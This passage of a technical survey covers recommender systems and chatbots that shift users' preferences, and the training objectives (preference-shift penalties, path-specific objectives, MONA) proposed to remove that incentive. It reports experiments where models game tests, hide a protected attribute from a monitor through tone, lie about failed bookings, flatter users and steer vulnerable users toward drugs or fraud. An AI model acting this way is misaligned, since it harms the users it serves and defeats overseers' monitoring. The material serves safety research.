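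To say that the assistant influenced Bob, one also has to say compared with what. Carroll and colleagues use the inaction baseline. They assume a policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ that always does nothing, and call the resulting distribution over sequences of cognitive states, $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$, the natural reward evolution. A policy $\pi$ influences the reward if

$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

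An objective creates an incentive for reward influence if all of its optimal policies influence the reward in this sense. Real-time reward creates this incentive for natural Bob at three steps, but not at one or two.

This definition gives different answers from the instrumental control incentive in the news recommender's diagram. The recommender with two posts to show had an instrumental control incentive, but it had no incentive for reward influence if its best choice left the reader with the same interests as inaction would have. However, the definition also counts influence that is only a side effect. If an objective rewarded random behaviour for its own sake, and that behaviour happened to change people, the objective would create an incentive for influence even though the change itself was not rewarded.

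### Longer horizons

Although Bob's case supports a short horizon, the clickbait example supports a longer one. In that example, a misleading headline gets a better reaction than ordinary news, but the user then becomes disillusioned with the recommendations. Suppose a trusting user scores clickbait at 3 and news at 2, while a disillusioned user scores everything at 1 from then on. A recommender with a horizon of one serves clickbait. With a horizon of two, starting with clickbait scores a total of 3 + 1 = 4, while starting with news keeps the user trusting and scores up to 2 + 3 = 5, so news is the better first choice.

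That total of 5 includes clickbait on the second day, when the recommender has no future ratings to lose. If the run ends after two days, the recommender finishes with clickbait. If it plans afresh every day and always looks two days ahead, it never reaches a last day and keeps serving news. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They add that longer horizons might also allow a recommender to learn that addicting users increases its total reward.

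They also prove a theorem about long horizons. It covers a finite DR-MDP with two reward functions and no randomness in its transitions. The user starts in cognitive state $\theta_0$, and only an influence action, available in some state that the assistant can reach, moves them to $\theta_\Delta$. Once there, they cannot return. Let $\bar r(\pi, s, \theta)$ be the average real-time reward per step over an endless run of policy $\pi$ from $(s, \theta)$, let $s'_\Delta$ be the state just after the influence action, and let $\Pi_0$ be the set of policies that never influence the user. If there is a policy $\pi$ for which

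$$\bar r(\pi, s'_\Delta, \theta_\Delta) - \max_{\pi_0 \in \Pi_0} \bar r(\pi_0, s_0, \theta_0) > \epsilon$$

for some positive $\epsilon$, then real-time reward creates an incentive for influence once the horizon is long enough.

The reason is that the assistant needs a fixed number of steps to change the user and gives up a fixed amount of reward in doing so, however long the run lasts. Afterwards it gains more than $\epsilon$ per step on average, so the total gain eventually exceeds the loss. With Bob, the averages are 100 and 10, so the assistant gains 90 points per step and makes up the initial loss of 110 in two steps. The theorem does not strictly apply to Bob, who recovers whenever the assistant stops, or to the letter assistant's user, whom a discouraging remark changes only some of the time, but the same arithmetic works for both.

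If the averages are equal, the theorem gives no guarantee. Carroll and colleagues construct one such case in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon and no even one. In another of their examples, influence loses 10 points on each of the first two steps and then gains 9, 8, 7 and so on, as if the user were tiring of it, while doing nothing gains 1 point per step. Influence is optimal only at horizons from 6 to 15, so a developer who checked only horizons of 5 and 20 would miss the problem.

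A system's horizon is not always obvious. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video by predicting how long the user would watch during the whole session. Each choice looked only one step ahead, but the predicted watch time also depended on later recommendations. Repeatedly deploying such a system, collecting new data and retraining it amounts to policy iteration, a standard method of finding the best long-term policy. Carroll and colleagues show that this process converges to that policy if the predictions are accurate enough, so the effective horizon is the length of a session. They caution that real predictions are less accurate and that users change between rounds of retraining.

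### Eight ways to decide whose preferences count

No choice of horizon removes every incentive, so Carroll and colleagues compare eight candidate objectives, listed here without the arguments of $R$. All but the last are expected values that the assistant maximises.

| Objective | Formula | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$ | Changing users pays if their new selves give higher scores |
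| Final reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}$ | Objections from earlier selves do not count at all |
| Initial reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}$ | Users get stuck with old preferences, or with the results of goals they no longer have |
| Natural shifts reward | $\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta$ | The assistant cannot aim to improve on how users would have developed, and may still influence them |
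| Constrained real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$, allowing only policies with $P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$ | Often only inaction remains |
| Myopic reward | $R_{\theta_t}$ for the current step alone | Quick forms of influence such as clickbait still pay, and the assistant is less capable |
| Privileged reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}$ for one chosen $\theta^*$ | Someone has to know which $\theta^*$ is right |
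| ParetoUD | A Pareto-efficient policy among those that every $\theta$ rates at least as highly as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

One defence of real-time reward is that if Bob's scores are correct, he really is better off as a happy conspiracy theorist. This assumes that satisfaction adds up over time and that different selves score on the same scale, and philosophers dispute both assumptions. Carroll and colleagues also give an example in which maximising real-time reward leads the assistant to influence a user who prefers inaction in both the natural and the influenced state. In the natural state, the user scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. In the influenced state, the scores are 25 and 20. Over two steps, inaction earns 5 + 5 = 10, while influence followed by inaction earns 0 + 25 = 25. The assistant influences the user only because the influenced self scores both actions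 20 points higher.

Final reward is appealing because people often judge best in hindsight. But it makes influencing Bob worthwhile even with a horizon of one, because Bob scores the assistant after it has changed him, and he then awards 100 points, where natural Bob would have awarded 10 for inaction. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people rate a response after reading it, so flattering the rater or hiding information can earn higher ratings.

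Under the initial reward objective, the assistant gets no credit for satisfying preferences it creates, but it can keep users from outgrowing the preferences they started with. Suppose a therapy chatbot learns Charlie's reward function while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It will then encourage those patterns, even if he would soon have begun to question them. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Similarly, if Bob were a conspiracy theorist at the start and later recovered by chance, an assistant with this objective would turn him back into one. Relearning a user's preferences every few months would not necessarily help, since a locked-in user will express the same preferences again.

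Maximising initial reward can also move people away from their initial preferences, as in an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is not pursuing this ambition, but an assistant could motivate him to. Once he became a poet, he would hate it and score each step of his new life at −10. The initial-reward objective depends only on his original ambition, so the best policy under that objective is to turn him into a poet and keep him one. This would remain the best policy however low his later scores were.

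The natural shifts objective, which researchers had already tried on simulated users, does no better here. Derek would have stayed ambitious without the assistant, so the objective still scores every outcome by his ambitious preferences. Under the myopic objective, the assistant also makes him a poet. Under real-time reward, it does not change him, although this is the objective that leads it to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

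Privileging one reward function works well if it is the right one, such as natural Bob's. Some philosophers would privilege the judgement of an ideally informed and impartial version of the person, but nobody can consult that version. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that people making decisions about their own lives use a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. If an assistant applied this to Bob's scores with fixed weights, it would leave him alone only if natural Bob received more than about 65% of the weight. Carroll and colleagues ask how to choose the weights, and warn that choosing them again at every decision could produce inconsistent plans.

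Their own proposal, ParetoUD, tries to allow good influence without having to define it. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total that reward function $\theta$ gives to policy $\pi$. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta.$$

Among such policies, the assistant picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that any other policy in the set that is better for one reward function is worse for another. For example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career he or she took up, but all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying undecided is worst. The assistant may therefore encourage either career. It does not have to compare scores between selves, because each self only compares the policy with inaction.

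This generalises a test that Pettigrew suggested for nudges, which requires the person to approve both before and after. It is stricter because the user must approve in every cognitive state they could reach under any policy, including states the assistant would never bring about. The test is therefore at least as hard to pass for a more persuasive assistant, which could bring its users into more states. That is welcome in a safety rule but severe for a therapy chatbot, since a treatment could fail because the user would reject it in one bizarre but reachable state, even if they would want it in all the others. In Bob's case, only inaction passes. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when nothing else passes, developers should reconsider whether to build the system.

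### The same numbers in a happier story

Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which will energise her, or do nothing, which will leave her tired. While tired, she scores inaction at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once energised, she scores inaction at −100 and a nudge at 100, and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. The scores and transitions are the same as Bob's.

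Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana, and few would let the assistant convert Bob. Yet any objective that depends only on the mathematical structure recommends the same policy for both. Carroll and colleagues imagine a single system that starts at random in one story or the other. If the two call for different treatment, the system will get one of them wrong whichever objective its designers choose. (Diana's case is itself debatable, since she may have good reasons for wanting to be left in peace.)

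An obvious reply is that the model leaves out whatever makes the two stories different. Carroll and colleagues concede that their argument depends partly on this omission, but they doubt that designers could identify everything relevant and get people to express it as rewards. In this case, the missing fact is fairly easy to name. The transition function $T$ specifies that the material changes Bob's mind but not whether it gives him any reasons, which is what matters on Klenk's account of manipulation. Like the two earlier models, this one also leaves out what the user knows about the assistant.

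Users in a DR-MDP can score the assistant's actions, but the model also gives them no direct way to score a change from one self to another. Tired Diana might dislike the nudge and still want to become someone who feels energetic, while Bob might be appalled by his future self. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model to include such preferences about preferences. This would distinguish the two stories if Diana and Bob did have those preferences. But an assistant could influence preferences about preferences too, so the extended model would still have to settle which self's preferences to trust.

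### What counts as doing nothing

The definition of influence and several of the eight objectives depend on the inaction baseline, and a recommender has no obvious one. Even in the clickbait example, no action amounts to doing nothing, so Carroll and colleagues treat serving news as inaction, a choice they describe as somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default instead, a recommender that served honest news would be the one influencing its users.

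The result also depends on when the comparison starts. The letter assistant's dependent user never recovers. If the baseline starts once the user is dependent, the user stays dependent under every policy, so by definition the assistant has no influence, even if it goes on profiting from that dependence. To detect the harm, an evaluator would have to start the baseline before the first discouraging remark, which requires data on users from before they had the product.

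The definition also counts any difference between the two distributions as influence, however small. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose limiting the amount of influence relative to a baseline policy, and accept that the right baseline depends on the context. Someone still has to decide how much influence to allow. Carroll and colleagues defend the inaction baseline as a tool for theoretical analysis and argue that developers should be more cautious about influence where that baseline is especially hard to specify.

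### Extensions and criticisms

Carroll and colleagues assume that the assistant knows all of the user's possible reward functions and how they change. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the ambiguity remains even with full knowledge. But anyone who wants to use the model has to get this knowledge from somewhere. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of whether assistants keep up with users whose preferences change over months, explains that ordinary chat logs are not enough because they do not reveal the underlying preferences, so nobody knows when or why a preference changed. The test therefore uses generated conversations in which a known life event causes each change. An assistant might, for example, keep answering in the Socratic style that a user once requested without noticing that later events have changed what she wants.

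Kanwal and Tran raise a more basic difficulty. Drawing on decades of research in psychology and economics, they argue that people often construct preferences when asked about them, rather than reporting ones they already have. For instance, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. If so, asking users questions to learn $R_\theta$ can change $\theta$. An assistant that asked Bob how he would feel about being a conspiracy theorist might already be influencing him.

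They also divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Alice's request for fast food then need not mean that her reward function has changed. She may have wanted both health and fast food all along, and the short-term want was stronger that day. A DR-MDP could represent this as two cognitive states, but the user would then seem to become a different person at each meal. Carroll and colleagues are reluctant to count hunger as a change in reward, but they accept this as a consequence of using learning methods that cannot tell the two apart.

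People's moral judgements raise the same problem. According to *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), designers should ideally follow a person's later decisions if they reflect well-formed preferences, but might ignore the change if the person had stopped deliberating over all the information. The two cases can look alike in a record of answers, so designers need to understand why the answers changed to tell them apart. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further and challenge the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values. If they are right, adding more reward functions to the model will not solve the problem.

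Lock-in can also arise without an assistant that plans or maximises anything. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. A user's values are a vector $V$, and the assistant's estimate of them, $M$, is a running average:

$$M(t+1) = (1-\lambda)\,M(t) + \lambda V(t).$$

At each step, the assistant pulls the user's values $V$ toward its estimate of them, $M$, by $\alpha(M - V)$, while experience pulls them toward the values $E$ that best suit current conditions by $w(E - V)$. Other people and chance also affect the user's values. Because $M is based on the past, a well-aligned assistant slows the user's adaptation to current conditions.

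A simple case shows by how much. Leave out other people and chance, and let $E$ move steadily by $v$ per step. Once the user is changing at the same speed, $M$ trails $V$ by $v/\lambda$, and $V$ trails $E$ by

$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the user is four times as far behind as they would be without an assistant. If the assistant updated its estimate fully at every step ($\lambda = 1$), the gap would be only 30% larger than without an assistant. This agrees with the conclusion of Tomašev and colleagues that assistants should adapt as their users change. They also describe a "trust trap", in which usage can stay high while the user and assistant both fall behind a changing world. This happens because people in their model use an assistant more when its estimate matches their current values.

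The model simulates abstract users, and its equations for how values change are assumptions rather than findings. It also avoids normative ambiguity by treating $E$ as the best values to have under current conditions, which resembles choosing a privileged reward function. Tomašev and colleagues say that $E$ measures social fit and is not an ethical prescription, and that resisting society is sometimes a moral necessity. A person who rightly resisted a bad social norm would still appear in their results as someone whose values had failed to adapt.

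## Training objectives that give no reward for influence

Developers who cannot decide which of a user's preferences should count may still be able to avoid rewarding a system for changing them. They can estimate how far the system would shift its users' preferences and penalize it for that shift. They can train the system as though its actions had no effect on the user. Or they can reward each action separately, so that an action gets no credit for rewards that come later. All three methods change only what the system is rewarded for, so people remain as easy to influence as before.

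### Penalising shifts in preferences

A company's choice of recommender can affect how its users' preferences change. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) try to predict those changes before anyone uses the new system.

In their model, the recommender offers a selection of items $s_t$ at each step and the user picks one, $x_t$. The user's preferences are a vector $u_t$, and the item's value to the user, or engagement, is $\hat r_t(u_t) = u_t^\top x_t$. In the experiments both vectors have length one, so engagement runs from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the opposite of what the user likes. The probability of picking item $x$ is

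$$P(x_t = x \mid s_t, u_t) \propto P(s_t = x)\, e^{\beta x^\top u_t},$$

where $P(s_t = x)$ is the item's share of the selection and $\beta$ measures how consistently users pick what they like.

Nobody can observe $u_t$, so Carroll and colleagues estimate it from behaviour:

1. They collect records of what earlier recommenders offered and what users picked.
2. They train a neural network to turn a user's record into a probability distribution over that user's next preferences. The choice formula converts this into a prediction of the next pick, and the actual pick corrects the network.
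3. They simulate the new recommender. It offers a selection, the network and the formula produce a pick, and the pick joins the record for the next round. Many such runs show where preferences would go.

The network learns how preferences change, but the designers have to supply the formula for how users choose. Without it, they could not tell whether someone who picks sport from a page full of sport loves sport or had little else to pick.

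To decide which changes to penalise, Carroll and colleagues name some "safe shifts" that they are fairly willing to trust. One is no change from the initial preferences $u_0$. Another is the change that would occur under a recommender that shows random content, which serves as their inaction baseline. They measure a recommender's distance from a safe shift by

$$D = \sum_t E\big[\hat r_t(u_t^{\pi}) - \hat r_t(u_t^{\text{safe}})\big].$$

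This is what the chosen items are worth to the user as the recommender has made them, minus what the same items would have been worth to the user on the safe path. It is large when people like what they get only because the recommender changed them. Subtracting $\nu_1$ times the distance from initial preferences and $\nu_2$ times the distance from the random-content path leaves

$$\sum_t E\big[(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\,\hat r_t(u_t^{\pi}) + \nu_1 \hat r_t(u_0) + \nu_2 \hat r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}})\big].$$

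Carroll and colleagues gave the three terms equal weight, so their objective is an equal mixture of real-time, initial and natural shifts reward from the list of eight objectives. These terms use, respectively, the user's current preferences, their original preferences, and the preferences they would have had without the system's influence.

They tested the method on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. In two regions of the circle, users chose more consistently, which made them more profitable. With random content, most users drifted toward one region. A recommender trained to maximise long-run engagement drove them to the other, where engagement was higher. The table gives the average value of ten picks when the designers know exactly how users change:

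| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By random-content preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty eventually served items that its users would originally have found worthless. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by 30%, a drop that Carroll and colleagues call slight but a company might not. The sum of the three scores rose from 6.33 to 16.05, but this is weak evidence of success because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that sum. Users' preferences also stayed visibly closer to the safe paths, which is stronger evidence.

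The penalised recommender also served items that suited users' initial preferences better than their current ones (6.21 compared with 5.28). This makes $D$ negative, so the penalty becomes a reward for favouring users' initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that optimising such a measure blindly would lead to lock-in.

In practice, designers would have to rely on the learned model of users. When Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders on that model, its estimate of the penalised recommender's total score was close to the true value (15.15 compared with 15.52). Its estimate for the unpenalised recommender was 7.17, more than twice the true score of 3.36. The model still ranked the two correctly, but its error favoured the recommender that designers would most need to flag.

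Moderate mistakes in the choice formula did little damage to the predictions, but larger ones did more. Designers can partly detect such mistakes, because a wrong formula also predicts users' picks less well. However, different preferences can lead to the same picks, so good predictions do not guarantee that the estimated preferences are right. The records also come from people whom earlier recommenders had already influenced. Carroll and colleagues therefore use later picks to estimate a user's initial preferences, then predict how those preferences would have changed if the user had seen random content. These estimates were somewhat less accurate than the ordinary forecasts.

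A model of users can be wrong in more basic ways when the system is a chatbot. *PRISM-X* (2026) compares people's conversations with chatbots to conversations in which a simulated user took the person's place. People were less sycophantic (less inclined to agree and validate) than the chatbots they talked to, but simulated users were more so. In the human conversations, sycophancy on each side encouraged it on the other, whereas when a simulated user became more sycophantic, the chatbot became less so in its next turn. A developer who estimated shifts from such simulations could miss the escalation that the penalty is supposed to prevent.

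### Training as if the user could not change

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) avoids specifying which shifts are acceptable. It divides the state into a robust part $S$ and a delicate part $Z$. A part is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. Someone's political beliefs may be an example.

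The agent then trains on an altered causal diagram, in which no path leads from its actions to $Z$, either directly or through $S$. To score an action $a$, the designers work out how $Z$ would develop under some default action $\bar a$. They then calculate the total reward $U(a, Z_{\bar a})$, letting $S$ respond to $a$ as usual while $Z$ follows its default course. Since $Z$ takes the same course in this calculation whatever the agent does, the agent gets no reward for changing it.

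The letter assistant shows the effect. Suppose that even a plain answer makes a self-reliant user dependent with probability 0.1, because the user gets less practice, while a discouraging remark still does so with probability 0.4. With two days left, a dependent user is worth 6 points and a self-reliant one 2.2. With three days left, the choices compare as follows, taking "the user stays self-reliant" as the default course:

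| Objective | Plain answer today | Discouraging remark today |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 2.2 = 3.58 | 0 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 2.2 = 3.72 |
| Path-specific | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |

Under the path-specific objective, the remark is one point worse at every horizon, so the assistant never makes it. But a user who gets only plain answers still has a 27% chance of being dependent after three days and a 96% chance after thirty. The objective gives the assistant no reason to cause or prevent this dependence.

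Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate state to be stable, meaning that unintended effects are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political beliefs might be relatively stable, since most people can think critically while others push them towards many different views. But they note that this could fail if the posts that most interest a person happen to be the ones that would radicalise them.

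An agent with this objective can also take advantage of a change once it has happened. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent fetching an ice cream can go the long way for 1 point, or push a person off the short path into a river and collect 10. With the path-specific objective, it goes the long way. When they made 10% of its actions random, it sometimes knocked the person in by accident and then took the short path, which raised its average reward to 1.43. They consider this a sensible response to new circumstances. The letter assistant would similarly continue to collect 3 points a day from anyone who had become dependent.

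Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method with population-based training in Krueger and colleagues' toy news recommender. To select among recommenders, they scored each one as if readers' interests had stayed fixed, developed under random recommendations or followed a simple rule. Each version slowed the drift in interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but none stopped it. Even completely random recommendations caused some drift. They did not apply the method to readers' loyalty, because they considered it fair to win loyalty with good service. A recommender could therefore still gain by changing who used the platform.

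To use this method, designers have to draw the causal diagram, decide which parts of the person are delicate, and observe those parts at least partly. For effects over more than one step, experiments alone cannot provide the estimates this method needs, because no experiment can produce a reader who saw a post yesterday but today has the interests of someone who did not. Designers have to simulate such a reader, which requires further assumptions.

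A wrong forecast of the default course may make the agent perform worse, but it does not restore the incentive as long as the forecast does not depend on the agent's actions. A mistake about which parts of the user's state to protect is more serious. If the designers protect beliefs but forget mood, the agent can still earn reward by changing the user's mood. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) describes an earlier version of the idea, in which a recommender earns reward for predicted clicks instead of actual ones, and warns that the predictions must leave out the effect of changed opinions. A company could break this rule without noticing if it kept updating its predictions with clicks from readers it had already influenced.

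### One step at a time, with an overseer's approval

Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA, relies on someone's judgement in place of a formal model of the user. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to choose the action that maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training never credits an action with rewards that arrive later. Any foresight has to come from the overseer, who must judge the action without seeing what it led to.

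An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning has an instrumental control incentive on every later state and reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has one only on the current step's state, reward and approval. Under MONA, if the overseer gives no approval for either action, the letter assistant gets 1 point for a plain answer and 0 for a discouraging remark, so it answers plainly no matter how many days remain.

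The result depends on what the overseer wants. In the original version of the example, where plain answers do not change the user, an overseer who cared only about usage and predicted it perfectly would give the remark 3.6 points of approval with three days left. The plain answer would get 2 points of approval, for a total of 3, so the assistant would discourage its user again. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that if approval equals the true future value of an action, the agent learns a policy as good as the best far-sighted one. MONA can therefore prevent influence that the overseer does not understand or would not endorse, but not influence that the operator wants.

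Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash in two two-step tasks. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on tests it had not seen.

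In the other task, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. By design, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning conveyed nationality through tone. It praised a Welsh applicant's "very low debt-to-income ratio" but stressed that an English applicant with identical finances had very little disposable income. The MONA model did not do this, and scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

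The loan task comes closer to influence on a reader because the model's summary sways a later decision, though the same model makes that decision and no person's views are at stake. In one variation, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The model in training soon learned to sway the frozen copy through tone. By the same logic, basing approval on whether a user came back the next day would restore the reward for making them come back.

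The results also depend on the overseer's preferences. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asks Lindner, who worked on MONA, why the model did not write trivial tests, since those were correct too. Lindner thinks the main reason is probably that the language model that rated the tests for correctness also slightly favoured thorough ones. If it had rated both kinds equally, MONA would not have discouraged trivial tests. For a chatbot, the overseer would likewise have to rate the first step of a manipulative plan at least slightly below an honest reply. To do so, the overseer needs some understanding of how people react, even if nobody writes it down as a response model.

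Training a chatbot on users' ratings of single replies already resembles MONA, so the approver can also be the person under influence. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot solve sycophancy, which earns its reward within a single step. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a milder example of such gaming in a chatbot trained to attract "love" reactions, which users often gave as they ended a conversation. In the most strongly optimised version, the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes ended conversations for no reason.

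An independent overseer can also be fooled. Filan describes an argument by Richard Ngo about an AI system that is writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines a finished book that will sell well, without realising that it would be propaganda for AI. The overseer's approval then rewards the first step of a long-term plan, although the agent optimises only one step. Lindner replies to such worries that people would probably find most of these first steps strange, and that a single step offers fewer ways to deceive them than a long sequence.

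### The cost in usefulness

Suppose the letter assistant could also explain its corrections. Explaining takes longer, so it earns only 0.9 points, but it keeps the user self-reliant. The plain answer still scores higher under the path-specific objective, by 3 points to 2.9 over three days, because that objective gives no credit for influence of any kind, including teaching.

In one game in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023), an agent sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and sends a signal to a player who bets on the number. The agent usually earns reward when the bet is right, but one time in ten it can earn more by misleading the player. A path-specific objective gives no reward for influencing the bet. Since this was the agent's only way to earn reward, it learned nothing under that objective. The player had to guess and could expect to be right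 a third of the time.

Sahbane and colleagues did better with "shielding", which checks each candidate policy for deception and keeps the last safe policy if the candidate fails. Their agent learned to report the number honestly. The check had to cover every possible situation, which was feasible only because the games were tiny, and it assumed that the designers knew how the player would respond. It also tests for false beliefs, so a true remark that made someone feel guilty would pass.

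The penalty on preference shifts is less absolute, because designers can adjust its weight, but it still applies to any good change that is missing from their list of safe shifts. For example, it could apply to a film recommender that helped someone discover a lasting love of documentaries, if random films would not have had the same effect.

With MONA, an overseer who valued teaching could give the explained correction 0.2 points of approval, so that it beat the plain answer by 1.1 to 1. How useful the agent can be then depends on the overseer's foresight. If approval reflects how well an expert would do from the next step onwards, the agent does at least as well as the expert. But it will tend to miss good strategies that no overseer would recognise, such as "Move 37" by the Go program AlphaGo, which looked like a blunder to top players. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for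 the systems of early 2025, both because of this drawback and because they thought the risks from those systems were still limited.

They measured part of the drawback in a small grid world, where the agent should push one box into a hole but can score twice if it first blocks a camera. When they made the approval less accurate, the agent had to plan more than one step ahead to do the task reliably, but it blocked the camera when it planned far enough ahead.

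*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses the same world to examine what happens when the overseer is a learned model. In the original data, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated 91.5% of the time, while MONA agents with a perfect overseer never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. With Heath's best learned overseer, the agent also never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most a few thousand steps, compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might raise that figure. It might also bring back the cheating, because an agent that rarely gets a box into the hole has had little chance to learn how to score twice.

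## A chatbot trained on its users' approval

When a company trains a chatbot on its users' ratings, the people the chatbot may influence decide which replies are reinforced. The ratings are free, and people return to a chatbot that pleases them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a language model learns from such ratings when some users reward harmful replies (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They call these users "gameable" because a chatbot can get their approval by harmful means. The experiments began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training.

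### The training loop

Users usually give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to one reply, whereas standard training on human feedback needs comparisons between two replies to the same message. Williams and colleagues therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only examples labelled good or bad. Each round went as follows:

1. The current model talked to a fresh set of simulated users.
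2. Another language model took the user's point of view and rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. KTO made replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely.

They repeated this until ratings stopped rising, and kept the highest-rated version, as a company would. Nobody showed the model how to manipulate, so it could learn a harmful reply only after producing something like it by chance.

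Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote about 128,000 opening situations on 28 topics. Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied the ratings and the users' later messages, except that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did the rating for advice on actions, where Llama was not realistic enough. There were four settings:

| Setting | Situation | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user is tempted by something harmful, such as gambling or drugs | Support for giving in | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
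| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user cannot see this | No mention of an error | To lie about the booking, stall, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on actions | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user tries it and has a good experience | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
| Political questions | A question reveals the user's politics | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

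Before training, the model behaved well in almost all cases, although it gave some bad advice about what to do and already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings and became more extreme as training went on. In one conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a lottery addiction wanted approval for selling medication from her pharmacy. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed the same problems.

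The settings differ in how far the reward depends on changing the user. When giving advice on actions, the model has an influence incentive, because its later ratings improve if it gets the user to do certain things. In booking, its reward is higher when the user believes something false. Conversations in therapy talk and political questions end after one reply, so the model is rewarded for telling users what they already want to hear and not for any lasting effect on them. Williams and colleagues use the term "feedback gaming" rather than tampering because the model exploits the way people rate without necessarily changing it.

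Conversations of up to ten steps did not lead to significantly more harm than those of one or two steps, probably because training became unstable. The observed harm did not require a long horizon, so MONA would not remove it if the users were the overseers.

### Two users in a hundred

In the first experiments, every user rewarded harmful replies. This is unrealistic for therapy conversations, since many people who ask for help with an addiction would prefer honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed these "gameable" users with users who gave high ratings to replies that discouraged the harmful behaviour. The chatbot also saw notes about each user, supposedly from earlier conversations, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

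Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users shrank.

A model trained with 10% gameable users changed its advice depending on how a user's profile described him. In one example, a restaurant owner three days clean of methamphetamine asked whether a small dose would help him stay awake at work. When his profile described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the model told him to take it. When it described him as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family, the model suggested exercise or meditation. The rest of his profile and his message were identical.

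An invented set of ratings shows why targeting pays and why it is hard to see:

| Policy | Gameable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 3 | 8 | 7.90 |
| Always harmful | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Harmful only to gameable users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

Targeting scores highest, but only 0.12 points above honesty. A developer watching the average would see satisfaction improve slightly, and a random sample of 100 conversations would contain about two harmful ones.

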